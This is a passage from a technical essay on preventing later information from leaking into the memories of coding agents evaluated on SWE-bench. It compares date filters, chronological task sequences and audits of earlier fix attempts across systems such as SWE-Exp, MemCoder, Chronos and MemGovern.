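Neither version limits the dates of lessons from other repositories. An agent working on a Django issue from 2019 could retrieve a lesson about a SymPy fix from 2021. Agents are therefore restricted to earlier material only within a repository, although Chen and colleagues write that agents in their setup "can only leverage past experiences".

A later fix to another project usually reveals nothing about the test bug, but it can do so because projects depend on one another and on the same language. SWE-bench includes both Matplotlib, a plotting library, and seaborn, which builds on it, so a seaborn fix may describe a change that Matplotlib had made shortly before. When Python 3.10 removed the old names of some standard classes in 2021, many projects had to make almost the same edit, so a lesson from one would be close to an answer for another.

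Such cases probably account for only a small part of the gain in SWE-Exp, though it's hard to say exactly how much. Almost all of the gain came from the part of the memory without a date limit, so a rerun with a date limit would be worthwhile. The filter defined above doesn't depend on the repository, so it applies to all of them without extra work. It would leave the oldest tasks with few lessons, but an agent deployed at that time would also have had few.

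#### Success labels from a future fix

Chen and colleagues label each attempt as a success or a failure by checking it against the known solution. In SWE-bench, that check uses tests that the developers wrote along with their fix. In the example above, an agent attempting issue A in January could have run the tests that existed then, but it could not have learned whether its patch would pass the developers' new tests until June.

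The label is therefore one of the entry's sources, and it dates from when the fix was merged. Removing the label doesn't make the lesson admissible in March, because SWE-Exp uses different prompts for successes and failures, so the lesson's wording still shows whether the attempt succeeded. Lessons from failed attempts also use the gold patch to explain what the agent got wrong. The evaluator can hold the lesson back until June, or have a model write a new one from the attempt and the test results available in January.

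A bare label is much less worrying than a lesson based on the patch, because it reveals only that a particular approach worked on some other bug. But labels also affect which advice a memory keeps, so over many tasks the agent could end up with better advice than it could have collected at the time.

### Material that carries no date of its own

Many items in a memory are derived from the project's history and have no obvious date. A file's creation time on the evaluator's computer doesn't help, because it shows when someone built the memory. The evaluator has to date each item from the material it was derived from.

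| Item | Date to use |
|---|---|
| Summary of a source file | the version of the code that the summary describes |
| Embedding of an issue | the last change to the text that went into it |
| Embedding model trained on the project | the newest example in its training data |
| Word counts in a search index | the newest entry counted |
| Link between two entries | the moment when the reason for the link appeared |
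| Setting chosen by experiment | the newest task used to choose it |

Leakage in file summaries is easy to miss because the summaries don't seem to depend on a date. If a model summarises `schema.py` from today's code, it may describe behaviour that the test fix introduced. RepoMem's choice of the 200 most frequently edited files also needs a cutoff date, since a count that runs up to today includes the edits made by the fix and its follow-ups.

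Writing 200 new summaries for each of 500 tasks would mean 100,000 summaries, but most files don't change between neighbouring tasks. Git gives identical contents the same identifier, so the evaluator can store each summary under that identifier and write a new one only when the file has changed.

For issues, the date depends on how much text the evaluator includes. *Mining Issue Trackers* suggests including the comments in an embedding, because they may contain information that is missing from the description. An embedding that includes comments has the date of the last one. An evaluator who wants to keep comments can compute a new embedding for the task that leaves out any written after the cutoff.

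#### How MemCoder dates its entries

MemCoder, described in *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), builds its memory from a project's commits. A language model reads each commit's message and code changes and adds keywords, a description of the problem, its cause and a summary of the solution. The system then computes an embedding from the keywords and the problem description.

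These entries are fairly easy to date because all the text in each one comes from a single commit, so the summary and the embedding can take the date that commit entered the project. The model might add something from its training data, but that is a problem for any summary. The paper's example also looks legitimate. On a Django task, the agent edited the wrong place without the memory, but with it, the agent retrieved an earlier commit that had changed a relevant function, which helped it fix the bug.

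According to the paper, the agent can retrieve only experiences "created prior to the corresponding test issue". The paper doesn't explain what "created" means for a commit, which a developer can create weeks before the project merges it. The formal description of a memory entry lists six parts, none of which is a date, and the retrieval step in the pseudocode takes only a query and the memory. The program may well store and check dates, but the paper doesn't describe how.

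This matters because the reported gains are large. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent resolved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified without the memory or MemCoder's other additions. It resolved 73.0% when it could search the raw commits and 76.4% when it could search the structured entries. A further component, which writes tests and reviews the patch, brought the rate to 77.8%. The memory thus accounts for 40 extra tasks, about twice as many as in SWE-Exp. Raw commits provide more than half of that gain, so a leak could come from the commits themselves as well as from the summaries. A check for leakage could start with the merge dates of the commits that the agent retrieved on those 40 tasks.

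#### Links that lead to later changes

Chronos adds another kind of derived material, a graph with one card for each merged pull request. Each card contains a summary, search terms, the reason for the change and the solution. Two cards can be linked because their pull requests changed mostly the same files, because one cites or follows up on the other, or because they share reviewers or a milestone. A search starts from up to five cards that match the query and follows the links for up to three steps.

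Such a graph would be dangerous without a filter, because a bug fix often changes the same files as the pull request that introduced the bug. A card reached in $h$ steps gets the score

$$s \cdot e^{-h/3} \cdot \Big(1 + \sum_i w_i\Big),$$

where $s$ is the similarity between the query and the starting card, and $w_i$ are the weights of the links along the way. Links between pull requests that changed the same files have the highest weights, up to 1.5. If the search starts from the change that caused the bug, the test fix is one step away and can score up to $1.79s$. No other card one step from the same start could score higher.

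Yin and colleagues prevent this by applying the date rule to the starting cards and again at every step of the search. Their cutoff is the creation time of the test pull request, and they exclude any pull request opened or merged at or after that time. Checking only the final list would be weaker because the search could pass through the test fix to an older pull request that the fix cites. The older pull request would satisfy the date rule, but the agent would see it because whoever wrote the fix had found it relevant.

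The rule as the paper describes it still has two gaps. One is that the model that writes the cards reads each pull request's discussion, which can include comments posted after the cutoff even if the pull request was merged before it. The card's availability time should therefore be the date of the latest comment the model read.

Links between pull requests can also leak later information. Chronos connects two pull requests when a comment on one mentions the other. Suppose a developer investigating the test bug comments on an old pull request, saying that it conflicts with another old one. Both pull requests are from before the cutoff, but the link between them comes from the investigation. Each link of this kind therefore needs the date of its comment.

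Neither gap is likely to explain much of Chronos's gain. With the model MiniMax M2.5, the full system resolved 79.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 79.0% when it searched the cards without the graph. That difference is four tasks, which is less than the five-task spread across five repeated runs of the full system. The late comments could matter more, since they affect the cards with or without the graph. The base agent resolved 76.4%, but part of the full system's improvement over it comes from producing two patches and choosing between them.

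Yin and colleagues also measured what each type of link contributes. Two members of the team judged how many of the ten cards retrieved for each task were useful. The average was 2.87 with the full graph and 1.24 without it. Removing any one of the looser types, which include mentions in comments, lowered the average by at most 0.18. An evaluator who can't date these mentions could leave them out and lose few useful cards.

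#### Settings chosen on the test tasks

Researchers also choose settings such as how many entries to retrieve. Chen and colleagues tried several numbers of lessons on SWE-bench Verified and found that retrieving one lesson worked best, with a resolve rate of 42.0%. Retrieving two lowered the rate to 39.8%, which cut the gain roughly in half. They chose the best setting using the same tasks on which they report results, so the published gain is probably somewhat too high even if no lesson leaked anything.

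Deng and colleagues explored the same kind of setting on 200 of the 500 test tasks. When the agent could search only once, retrieving more than eight commits brought little further improvement. MemCoder's reviewing component is also instructed to start with eight commits, but they don't say whether they chose that number because of the experiment.

Prompts are settings too, and Sehgal and colleagues report that they developed INQUEST's prompts on 111 reports from the test group. When they recalculated the results without those reports, the main accuracy figures didn't change. A researcher who has already tuned a memory on some of the test tasks can easily do the same by leaving those tasks out of the score.

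## Running tasks in chronological order so that memory grows only from the past

An evaluator can start with an empty memory instead of filtering a finished one. The agent works through a project's old tasks in chronological order and saves something after each, so its memory contains only material from tasks it has already worked on. This suits memories of the agent's own attempts, especially in systems that keep rewriting their entries. For example, A-Mem, one of the systems tested in *MemDev-Bench*, can revise the description of an old note when a new one arrives. Once a later task has changed a note, a date filter has to discard it, but a memory built in order still has the earlier version when the agent needs it.

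### The procedure

1. Sort the project's tasks by date and choose a cutoff for each task that counts towards the score.
2. Start with an empty store and switch off any other memory the agent has. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one built in.
3. Give the agent the first task with the code at that task's base commit, and let the memory system save what it wants from the attempt.
4. Reset the code and continue with the next task until you reach a scored one.
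5. Freeze the store by making a read-only copy.
6. Run the scored task several times, each time in a fresh environment with the frozen copy. Run the no-memory baseline equally often.
7. If the sequence continues, let one of these attempts write to the main store, and decide beforehand which one. Picking a successful attempt afterwards would use the hidden tests to choose what the agent remembers.

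If memory were not frozen across repeated runs of a task, the second run could retrieve the first run's attempt at the same bug, and the third could retrieve both. The score would then average first, second and third tries, although a deployed agent normally gets only one.

Removing write access is safer than asking the agent not to write. In *SWE Context Bench*, agents using a memory service called Supermemory had a tool that could save entries, and their instructions said "Do not save the new issue to memory". The instruction probably worked most of the time, but if an agent ignored it even once, the saved entry could affect every later run.

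### One sequence per repository

Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025), in *SWE-Bench-CL*, arranged 273 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks into eight sequences, one per repository, with 19 to 50 tasks each. After each attempt, the memory stores a summary of the problem and the solution, the tools the agent used and whether it succeeded. At the start of the next task, the agent gets the most similar past attempts.

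The tasks may not be in chronological order. The paper's limitations section says that they strictly are, but the section on construction says that the researchers sorted them by creation date and then by difficulty, with easier tasks first. If date took priority, difficulty would almost never matter, because two issues rarely have the same creation time. The task counts suggest that difficulty took priority. All 50 Django tasks are in the easiest class (fixes that take a person under 15 minutes), which would be unlikely if they were simply the 50 oldest. If the 15 easy and 19 medium Matplotlib tasks were sorted by difficulty, the agent would work through years of easy bugs and then go back to the oldest medium one with later material already in memory. The dataset includes creation dates, so anyone who uses it can re-sort the tasks by date.

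Some of the proposed measures also undo the benefit of the order. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the success rate on task $j$ after the agent has worked through the first $i$ tasks, and $a_{0,j}$ the rate with no experience. Forward transfer is the average gain on the next task in a sequence of $N$:

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left(a_{i,i+1}-a_{0,i+1}\right).$$

This is what an evaluator wants to measure. But Joshi and colleagues also retest old tasks after new ones to see whether the agent has forgotten anything. By then, the memory contains the agent's earlier attempt at the same task and everything that came later. Retesting makes sense for a model whose weights change with training, but with a searchable store it mostly measures lookup. The paper's proposed combined score adds the two kinds of measure.

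The paper has no usable result on memory yet. In a first trial, pass rates were mostly below 8.5%, and the agents with memory did about as well as those without it, or slightly worse. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to test environments that didn't match the tasks, which also filled the memory with failed attempts. The trial's prompt template had a slot for files to consider "based on gold solution", a leak that ordering the tasks chronologically would not prevent.

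### A separate history for each test task

*MemDev-Bench* gives each of its 555 test tasks its own history of earlier pull requests, about nine on average and 4,869 in total. The tasks cover 22 repositories in four programming languages, with 344 taken from SWE-bench Verified and 211 from SWE-bench Pro, which has larger changes.

The team looked for earlier pull requests by following references from the test pull request and its issues for up to two steps, and by searching the history of the files that the test pull request changed. Candidates from the file-history search had to share at least three changed files with the test pull request (or all of them, if it changed fewer than three) and be similar to it in content. The team applied the cutoff rule described earlier and screened out near-copies of the fix.

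It then turned each earlier pull request into a task an agent can attempt. To do this, it separated the tests from the solution, rebuilt the software environment of the time, and ran the tests three times with and without the solution to find those that consistently fail before the fix and pass after it.

Each earlier task also has a relevance grade. A strongly related task helps directly, for example by having the same root cause, while a weakly related task gives useful background. A language model proposed the grades, and three engineers checked them all and kept 87.8%. In the Verified part, 40.1% of the earlier tasks are strongly or weakly related to their test task.

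Everything in these histories is from before the cutoff, but the team used the real fix to select it. The agent therefore got a short list of past changes to the files it would have to edit, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. The list could have leaked the location of the fix, though it seems to have made little difference, because memory hardly ever improved the agent's choice of files. Still, the results show how memory performs after someone has picked out a promising part of the history.

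#### What memory gained and lost

The experiments used Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the Verified part. In three runs without memory, the agent failed 133 tasks at least twice and solved the other 211 at least twice. The team kept all 133 failed tasks and sampled 50 of the solved ones. It then reran the no-memory baseline, because an agent tends to do better by chance when it retries tasks chosen for its failures, and reusing the old runs would have credited that improvement to memory.

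The table shows averages across five memory systems. "Related" histories contain 3 to 10 related tasks, "mixed" ones add unrelated tasks, and "long" ones contain 13 to 35 tasks from the same repository, including all the related ones. The resolve rate with memory is the baseline plus the gains minus the losses.

| Tasks | History | Without memory | With memory | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
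| 133 mostly failed | related | 35.3% | 39.9% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| 133 mostly failed | mixed | 35.3% | 38.8% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| 133 mostly failed | long | 35.3% | 40.0% | 11.7% | 7.0% |
| 50 mostly solved | related | 94.0% | 94.9% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| 50 mostly solved | mixed | 94.0% | 93.5% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 50 mostly solved | long | 94.0% | 93.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% |

Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives an average gain of roughly 1 to 2.3 points across all 344 tasks. The estimate is rough because it uses only 50 of the solved tasks, but it is a useful reference for memory restricted by a cutoff. The best system, Claude-Mem with a long history, would gain about 4.5 points.

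Some of the gains and losses are due to chance, since two runs without memory would also disagree on some tasks. To find losses that memory caused, the team read failed runs on 76 tasks that the agent had always solved without memory. In 115 cases, a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component, frequently after it had found the right file.

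The evidence is mixed for the team's conclusion that unrelated history tends to increase the losses. Losses rose when unrelated tasks were added to the related ones, but on the harder group they fell back to 7.0% with the long histories, where most of the tasks had been chosen for other bugs.

A wider test of 29 other systems on 150 tasks gave resolve rates from 46.0% to 52.7%, with an average of 49.5%, compared with 47.8% without memory. A plain keyword search reached 50.0%. Each system had only one run, so the top of the ranking is partly due to chance. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier agent, CTIM-Rover, did no better with memories from other tasks than without them, and that its developers thought distracting memories were a likely cause.

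### One snapshot and the pull requests after it

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation*, use a single snapshot instead of running tasks in sequence. They build the agent's knowledge from the source files, commit history and documentation as they stood on a date $T_0$, then test the agent on pull requests merged between $T_0$ and a later date $T_1$. The same agent attempts each task with and without this knowledge, always on the code from $T_0$.

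This is the safe form of the single-date cutoff. The evaluator can run the tasks in any order or in parallel, but the code goes out of date along with the knowledge. An agent working on a change from just before $T_1$ won't see any file created after $T_0$.

The rule uses only the merge date, so a pull request already open at $T_0$ can become a test task. This is harmless with the sources Sun and colleagues list, but a memory that includes pull request discussions could contain the proposed fix. Evaluators who include these discussions should also require that the test issue and its pull request were opened after $T_0$.

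Sun and colleagues have so far reported only the runs without the extra knowledge, on two open-source projects, DragonFly and React. Those runs show that later information can also get in through the task descriptions, which a language model writes from the finished pull requests. The researchers scored the agent's choice of files with F1, which combines the share of the correct files that it chose with the share of its chosen files that were correct. On DragonFly, the strongest model scored 0.30 when the description only restated the title and 0.81 when it included hints about the fix. On React, the scores were 0.23 and 0.81.

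They recommend a middle level that names the affected component but no functions, which gave 0.72 and 0.61. A real user might not have known the component, though. Both versions of the agent get the same description, so it doesn't directly favour memory, but it may reduce how much memory can help. Using the original issue text, where there is one, avoids the problem.

### A pool of attempts without a time rule

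The pool in the smaller version of *SWE Context Bench* consists of transcripts of an agent's attempts at SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks from SWE-bench. The researchers found the 99 test tasks by following references from the issues and pull requests behind the pool to other issues and pull requests. *MemDev-Bench* objects that nothing requires a stored attempt to come from before the test task. The *SWE Context Bench* paper supports this objection, since it describes checks that each test task is related to a pool task and has a clear problem and solution, but no comparison of dates.

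The direction of the references makes the problem more likely. People mostly refer to things that already exist, so a pull request usually cites older issues. In this benchmark, the citing item is in the pool and the cited item becomes the test, so many stored attempts may come from later bugs than the ones they are supposed to help with. *REM* happens to list two such pairs. The scikit-learn test tasks numbered 25365 and 25763 both have 26323 as their related attempt, and GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so 26323 was opened last. (That transcript is missing from the released pool, so these two pairs couldn't have affected the scores in *REM*.)

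Also, 25 of the 99 test tasks have the same fixing pull request as a task in the pool, so the agent has already practised on a bug that the same change fixed.

The leak is milder than it would be if memory stored gold patches, because the transcripts record the agent's own attempts, and the agent had only the issue text and the code, with the Git history removed. But the code can still reveal the fix. If a pool task is a year newer than the test bug, its base commit probably contains the fix for that bug, and the transcript may quote the repaired function.

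It is hard to say how much this affected any result. In the original experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 26 of the 99 tasks without memory, 34 when it received a summary of the related attempt, and 22 when it had to choose a summary itself. *REM* repeated the first comparison with the same model in a different agent, which solved 23 tasks with or without the summary. Because the gain disappeared when the agent changed, it is weak evidence that memory helps and equally weak evidence of a leak.

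*REM*'s own method condenses each transcript in the same pool into a document of about 270 tokens (word fragments) on how the agent located, understood, fixed and checked the bug. The agent reads the best-matching document at the start of a new task. If one of its checks then fails, it also sees the edits from the matching attempt, once. Over three runs of the 99 tasks, the agent produced 82 solutions with this memory and 74 without it. The paper reports a p-value of 0.22, meaning a difference this large would be fairly common even if memory had no effect. Three tasks with revealing transcripts could also account for the eight extra solutions, since each task was run three times, and the researchers didn't measure how closely the stored patches resemble the gold ones.

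The same documents lowered the scores of the two strongest models, which does count against a large leak. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 47 solved tasks to 39. These were single runs, but a strong model would presumably have used the answers if the documents had contained them.

Researchers who want to keep using this pool can date each attempt by its base commit or the latest edit to its issue text, whichever is later, and hide attempts dated after the test cutoff. The same applies to the 20-point gain reported in Memorix, which relies on the same 99 tasks.

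### When the order is right and later material still gets in

Suppose users file issue A in January and issue B in March, and developers fix B in April and A in June. Sorting the tasks by filing date puts A first. For A, the benchmark gives the agent the code from just before the June fix, and that code already contains the fix for B. When the agent moves on to B, its notes on A may describe that fix.

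Sorting by fix date puts B first and prevents this. The agent then works on A, a January issue, with lessons from April. If the cutoff is the creation of the issue, neither task may inform the other, and no sequence can arrange that. The date rule for entries applies to whole tasks as well, so task $i$ may inform task $j$ only if

$$r_i < c_j,$$

where $c_j$ is the cutoff of task $j$ and $r_i$ is the latest date of anything that the agent saw or received during task $i$. For two tasks that overlap in time, this can fail in both directions.

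The evaluator can solve the problem by separating when the agent attempts a task from when the lessons of that attempt enter the memory. The evaluator freezes a copy of the memory at each task's cutoff and runs the task with that copy. The lessons then wait in a queue until the calendar reaches $r_i$, which requires no extra runs. In the example, the agent attempts A with the January memory and B with the March memory, and neither attempt uses lessons from the other. The lessons from B enter the memory in April and those from A in June, so the agent can use both on an issue filed in July.

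The queue also determines when the agent can receive feedback. An evaluator may tell the agent whether the hidden tests passed, or show it the gold patch, but not before the date of the developers' fix, as with the labels in SWE-Exp. The success labels in *SWE-Bench-CL* would need the same treatment if they come from the benchmark's tests. A study should also report what feedback the agent received, because learning from the developers' patches is a different ability from learning from its own attempts.

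Parallel runs can break the order too. Evaluators often run dozens of tasks at once to save time, and if these share a memory store, a quick task from 2021 can write to it before a slow one from 2019 has finished reading. The result then depends on machine speed. *MemDev-Bench* prevents this by giving each test task its own store. If a memory service runs on a provider's servers, creating a fresh environment on the evaluator's computer doesn't empty it. Evaluators can check whether memory carries over between runs by saving a made-up phrase in one and searching for it in another.

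### What each design costs

| Design | Memory available to a test task | Protection against later material | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench-CL* | 0 to 49 attempts in the same repository | place in the sequence, if sorted by date | little memory for early tasks |
| *MemDev-Bench* | 3 to 35 attempts | earlier pull requests had ended before the test one began | thousands of extra runs |
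| Sun and colleagues | project history up to $T_0$ | one date for all tasks | ageing memory and code |
| *SWE Context Bench*, smaller version | 300 attempts | no time rule | attempts from later bugs |

Building a memory in order requires many preparatory runs that filtering a finished store does not. The long histories in *MemDev-Bench* contain 13 to 35 earlier tasks for each of 183 test tasks, so each memory system needs between about 2,400 and 6,400 preparatory runs to support 549 scored runs, unless some preparatory runs can be reused.

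A memory that starts empty can't help with the first task and can help only a little with the next few. In a sequence of 50 tasks, the average task has 24.5 earlier attempts to draw on, while RepoMem could search 7,000 commits. The attempts may not be very relevant either. Joshi and colleagues compared the gold patches in their benchmark on a text similarity scale where 1 means the same mix of words. The average was 0.18, and only one pair scored above 0.4. The average gain over the whole sequence therefore understates the gain from a mature memory. Evaluators can leave the early tasks out of the score or report the gain by position in the sequence, as long as they measure the baseline on the same tasks, since later tasks may be harder or easier.

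The evaluator also can't shuffle the tasks to see how much the result depends on their order. A misleading lesson from the third task could affect the next 47, and repeating a scored run from the frozen store would only repeat the effect. The evaluator can measure this by rerunning the whole sequence from an empty memory, perhaps leaving out a few random tasks each time. Giving each test task a separate history reduces the problem, because a bad lesson then affects only one test task and these effects largely average out.

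Evaluators must also choose whether to keep the agent's edits between tasks. The designs in the table all replace them with the project's real code before the next task. *ChainSWE* (2026) lets the edits accumulate while the agent fixes a chain of connected bugs. Success per bug fell by up to 70% at the end of the longest chains, and giving the agent the history of its earlier fixes helped only slightly. *CoReMem* (2026) also carries the agent's code from one task to the next. This is closer to how an agent would maintain a project alone, but a low score may then reflect the agent's own broken code. An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of memory should reset the code.

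For a memory made of commits and past issues, filtering takes less work and gives even the first task a full history. Running tasks in order is worth the extra work when the memory consists of the agent's own attempts or is continually rewritten. An evaluator can also do both, by loading the project history up to the first cutoff and letting the agent add its own experience from there, so that the early tasks don't start with an empty memory.

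## Deciding what to do with earlier attempts at the same fix

A date filter and a chronological run both keep out material from after the cutoff, but an older entry can still contain the fix. If the agent's copy of the code already included that fix, there would be nothing left to do, so the entry must either come from outside that code, for example from a pull request that nobody merged, or concern the same mistake in another place.

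### How an older entry can contain the answer

Abandoned pull requests are the most obvious source of earlier attempts. A contributor proposes a fix, the reviewers object or lose interest, and later someone submits a version that the project accepts. The benchmark records only the accepted version, but the abandoned one may change the same lines.

Projects that maintain several releases also copy fixes between branches. A backport copies a fix to an older release, usually after the fix reaches the main branch, so a cutoff normally excludes the backport. For example, pytest's PR 7220 replaced an earlier attempt, PR 6429, and the developers then copied it to the 5.4 release as PR 7285. A cutoff at the creation of PR 7220 excludes the backport but could admit the earlier attempt. Some developers instead fix the release branch first, and that fix is then older than the gold patch and nearly identical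 to it.

A duplicate report reveals less if it only repeats the symptoms, but it may also contain a diagnosis. Suppose two users report the same bug, one in January and one in March, and the benchmark uses the March report. If a developer identified the faulty line in a February comment on the January report, filtering by date won't remove that comment because it predates the March report.

The hardest entries to classify are near-identical fixes to different bugs. If developers corrected a mistake in a project's PostgreSQL code in January and the test issue concerns the same mistake in its MySQL code, the January patch is almost the answer, but it is also the kind of experience a memory is supposed to supply.

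How many earlier attempts at the same fix a memory contains depends on where its entries come from. A memory of main-branch commits, like RepoMem's, has no abandoned pull requests, and the code the agent works on already includes those commits. A memory that collects pull requests from the tracker is more likely to contain such attempts.

### How MemGovern selected its cards

MemGovern is such a memory, which Wang and colleagues built from active GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars, scored by stars, issues and pull requests. They collected about 150,000 sets from these repositories, each containing an issue, a pull request and a patch. They required a link between the issue and merged code, a readable patch and some diagnostic evidence such as an error trace, and they dropped discussions with too little technical content.

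GPT-5.1 then turned each set into a card. Each card contains the symptoms, cause and repair strategy, along with a digest of three to eight important changes and the tests that verify the fix. The instructions forbid pasting the patch itself. A language model scored each card and sent weak parts back for rewriting, up to three times. Removing duplicates within the collection left 135,000 cards.

None of these steps compares the cards with the benchmark. Wang and colleagues describe no date cutoff, no exclusion of the test issues or their repositories, and no check for leakage. The only limitation they discuss is the extra text the agent has to process.

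MemGovern tested its agent with between 10% and 100% of the cards, and the resolve rate rose steadily as the share increased. The paper concludes that the method doesn't depend on "a small subset of exceptional examples". This result doesn't rule out a large leak, which could produce the same curve. If 40 tasks each had one revealing card, a random tenth of the collection would contain about four of those cards and a random half about 20, so the gain would also rise steadily.

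Another of their comparisons is better evidence against a large leak. The agent's gains were smaller and less stable when it searched the raw pull requests and patches instead of the cards, even though raw records of the test fixes would have given it the exact code to copy. But it may have had more trouble finding those records, since the raw text is long and full of unrelated discussion.

In one case study, the agent has to fix how Django handles `memoryview` objects, a Python type for binary data, in web responses. The card's strategy reads "Handle memoryview and bytearray objects", which nearly restates the solution. The card could come from a different bug with the same symptom or from work on the test issue itself, but Wang and colleagues don't name its source.

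### What an audit of the cards found

*Delivered, Not Used* traced some of the cards back to GitHub. The researchers ran an agent with MemGovern on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times each. A language model given the gold patch then read the transcripts and judged whether each card the agent received had influenced its work and whether that influence had helped.

They found five cards that came from work on the test problem itself:

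- On sphinx-8475, the card comes from PR 8131, whose fix a developer later copied into the benchmark's pull request. Its advice is to catch an error about too many redirects and retry with a different kind of web request, which matches the gold patch.
- On sympy-13974, the card comes from PR 13784, another attempt to solve the same issue.
- On pytest-5840, the example mentioned earlier, it comes from the superseded PR 5823.
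- On sympy-20438, it comes from PR 16764. The text of the test issue reproduces a comment from that pull request's discussion.
- On django-14170, it comes from PR 14157, an attempt that took a different approach from the accepted fix.

The two SymPy cards and the pytest card account for 7 of the 84 uses that the judge rated as beneficial, or 8.3%. That is a minimum, because the researchers reviewed only selected cards and didn't measure the overlap across the whole collection. The figure also depends on the judge's ratings, which they didn't compare with human ratings.

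The Sphinx card isn't one of the seven, although it contains the answer. The agent used only about half of the relevant cards it received.

Even if each of the seven uses had turned a failure into a success, the resolve rate over the 2,000 runs would have risen by only 0.35 points. MemGovern's resolve rate in these runs was also within 0.4 points of the no-memory baseline, so there was no large gain to explain.

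I wouldn't use this to rule out leakage as a source of the gains of 2.4 to 9.4 points that Wang and colleagues reported. They used other models and a different agent, and a weaker model might rely on a revealing card more often. The overlap would be easy to measure, since the cards have identifiers that lead back to GitHub. Someone could list the pull requests linked to each of the 500 test issues and look for cards made from them.

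By contrast, the judge rated the Django card as harmful in all four runs, which account for 4 of the 10 harmful uses of MemGovern. At least three of those four runs failed. The card recommended removing an optimization that the accepted fix kept and corrected.

This card's presence in the collection is odd, since cards must link to merged code. The missing merge records mentioned earlier may explain it. A collector who wants the fixes that maintainers applied by hand has to accept closed pull requests, which may include some that were rejected.

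### Which cutoffs would have excluded the cards

All five source pull requests have lower numbers than the benchmark's pull requests, so they were opened earlier. Whether a cutoff excludes them depends on when the test issue was filed and how much of each pull request existed by the cutoff.

The Django case has the clearest dates. In *Query optimization in YearLookup breaks filtering by "__iso_year"*, Demmer (2021) reported on 19 March that searching by ISO year returned the wrong records. ISO years start on a Monday near 1 January, but Django's shortcut for year searches used 1 January to 31 December as the limits. Three minutes after filing the ticket, Demmer linked PR 14157, which removed the shortcut.

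On 22 March a maintainer replied that Django could keep the optimization with different limits, and named a Python function for calculating them. PR 14170 followed on 23 March, and the project accepted it the next day.

A cutoff at the creation of PR 14170 would admit both the first patch and the maintainer's reply. The reply contains most of the right answer, but it is on Django's own tracker, so a memory built only from GitHub would give the agent the rejected idea without the objection to it. A cutoff at the creation of the ticket excludes both the patch and the reply, provided the filter uses the date the pull request became public. Demmer had probably written the patch before filing the ticket, so a filter on commit dates might admit it.

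The benchmark's fix for pytest, *Fix regression due to different cases on Windows (#5840)*, concerns an error listed as issue 5819 in the changelog reproduced by openSUSE, a Linux distribution. Issues and pull requests share one numbering, so PR 5823 must have come after the issue and before the fix.

The table shows what each cutoff would do with the patch behind each card, as it stood at the time.

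| Test task | Source of the card | Cutoff at issue creation | Cutoff at PR creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-14170 | PR 14157 | excludes it | admits it |
| pytest-5840 | PR 5823 | excludes it | admits it |
| sympy-13974 | PR 13784 | very probably excludes it | admits it |
| sphinx-8475 | PR 8131 | excludes it only if the issue came first | probably admits it |
| sympy-20438 | PR 16764 | could admit it | admits it |

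In the last case, the test issue repeats an earlier comment, so the pull request must have existed before the issue. The strictest cutoff could therefore admit its patch, and the whole card if nothing in the card came later. For sympy-13974, the exclusion is very probable but not certain, because a developer can propose a patch before anyone files the issue it solves.

A cutoff at PR creation excludes more material if earlier pull requests must also have ended by then, as *MemDev-Bench* requires. Developers often leave an abandoned attempt open until the project accepts its replacement, so the agent wouldn't see that attempt even though a developer at the time could have read it.

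### Should the agent see them?

People usually read a gain from memory as evidence that experience with old bugs helps with new ones. The argument for removing these entries is that an agent can succeed by copying an earlier patch for the test bug, which is little evidence of how it would do on a bug that nobody has worked on.

The benchmark also selects for bugs that someone eventually fixed, so another developer may have later completed an abandoned attempt. A deployed agent gets open issues, and some of the earlier attempts at those will never lead to a fix. Keeping the attempts in the memory may therefore overstate how much they help in practice. Teams are also less likely to give an agent an issue that somebody is already working on.

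One argument for keeping the entries is that a deployed agent would have had them. Demmer's ticket even links to the first patch. If a finished fix already exists on another branch, a maintainer would want the agent to find it rather than waste time writing a new one.

Removing earlier attempts can also inflate a memory's score. Without the five cards from the audit, MemGovern would lose at least seven beneficial uses but also four harmful ones. Old trackers contain many rejected ideas, and an agent has to recognize them as rejected. If an evaluator removes every attempt at the test bug, the score no longer reflects the risk that the agent will reuse a rejected fix.

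Sehgal and colleagues combine the two positions in INQUEST. Their date rule keeps the material a deployed system would have had, but their duplicate rule then removes some of it.

I would exclude earlier attempts at the test issue from the agent's memory when computing the main score, mostly because of how the benchmark selects its bugs. The case for excluding them is stronger when the cutoff is PR creation, since that cutoff also admits attempts people made in response to the report. But I would keep fixes to other bugs, however similar they are. Removing old fixes because they resemble the gold patch would strip the memory of its most useful legitimate entries.

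### Ways to find them

RepoMem, INQUEST and MemDev-Bench each screen for such entries in a different way.

| Screen | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| RepoMem | the text of past issues and the test issue | duplicates in different words |
| INQUEST | duplicate links and fix commits | unmarked duplicates, copied commits, abandoned patches |
| *MemDev-Bench* | past changes and the real fix, with human review | cases that reviewers misjudge |

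RepoMem's comparison of texts takes little compute and requires no input from the project's developers. However, it can miss an earlier report of the same bug if two people describe the bug very differently, for instance if one reports an error message and the other a wrong result. It can also remove an unrelated issue, because many reports share a template or a long error trace.

INQUEST's links are more reliable, but they depend on someone having marked the duplicate. A shared commit is also easy to miss if a developer copied the fix, because Git gives the copy a new identifier. These gaps matter less for INQUEST, which stores only resolved issues with a fix on the main branch. A screen for MemGovern would also have to cover abandoned pull requests.

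The evaluator can decide what to remove using every duplicate link available today, even one that a maintainer added years after the cutoff. This doesn't cause leakage because the agent doesn't read the links.

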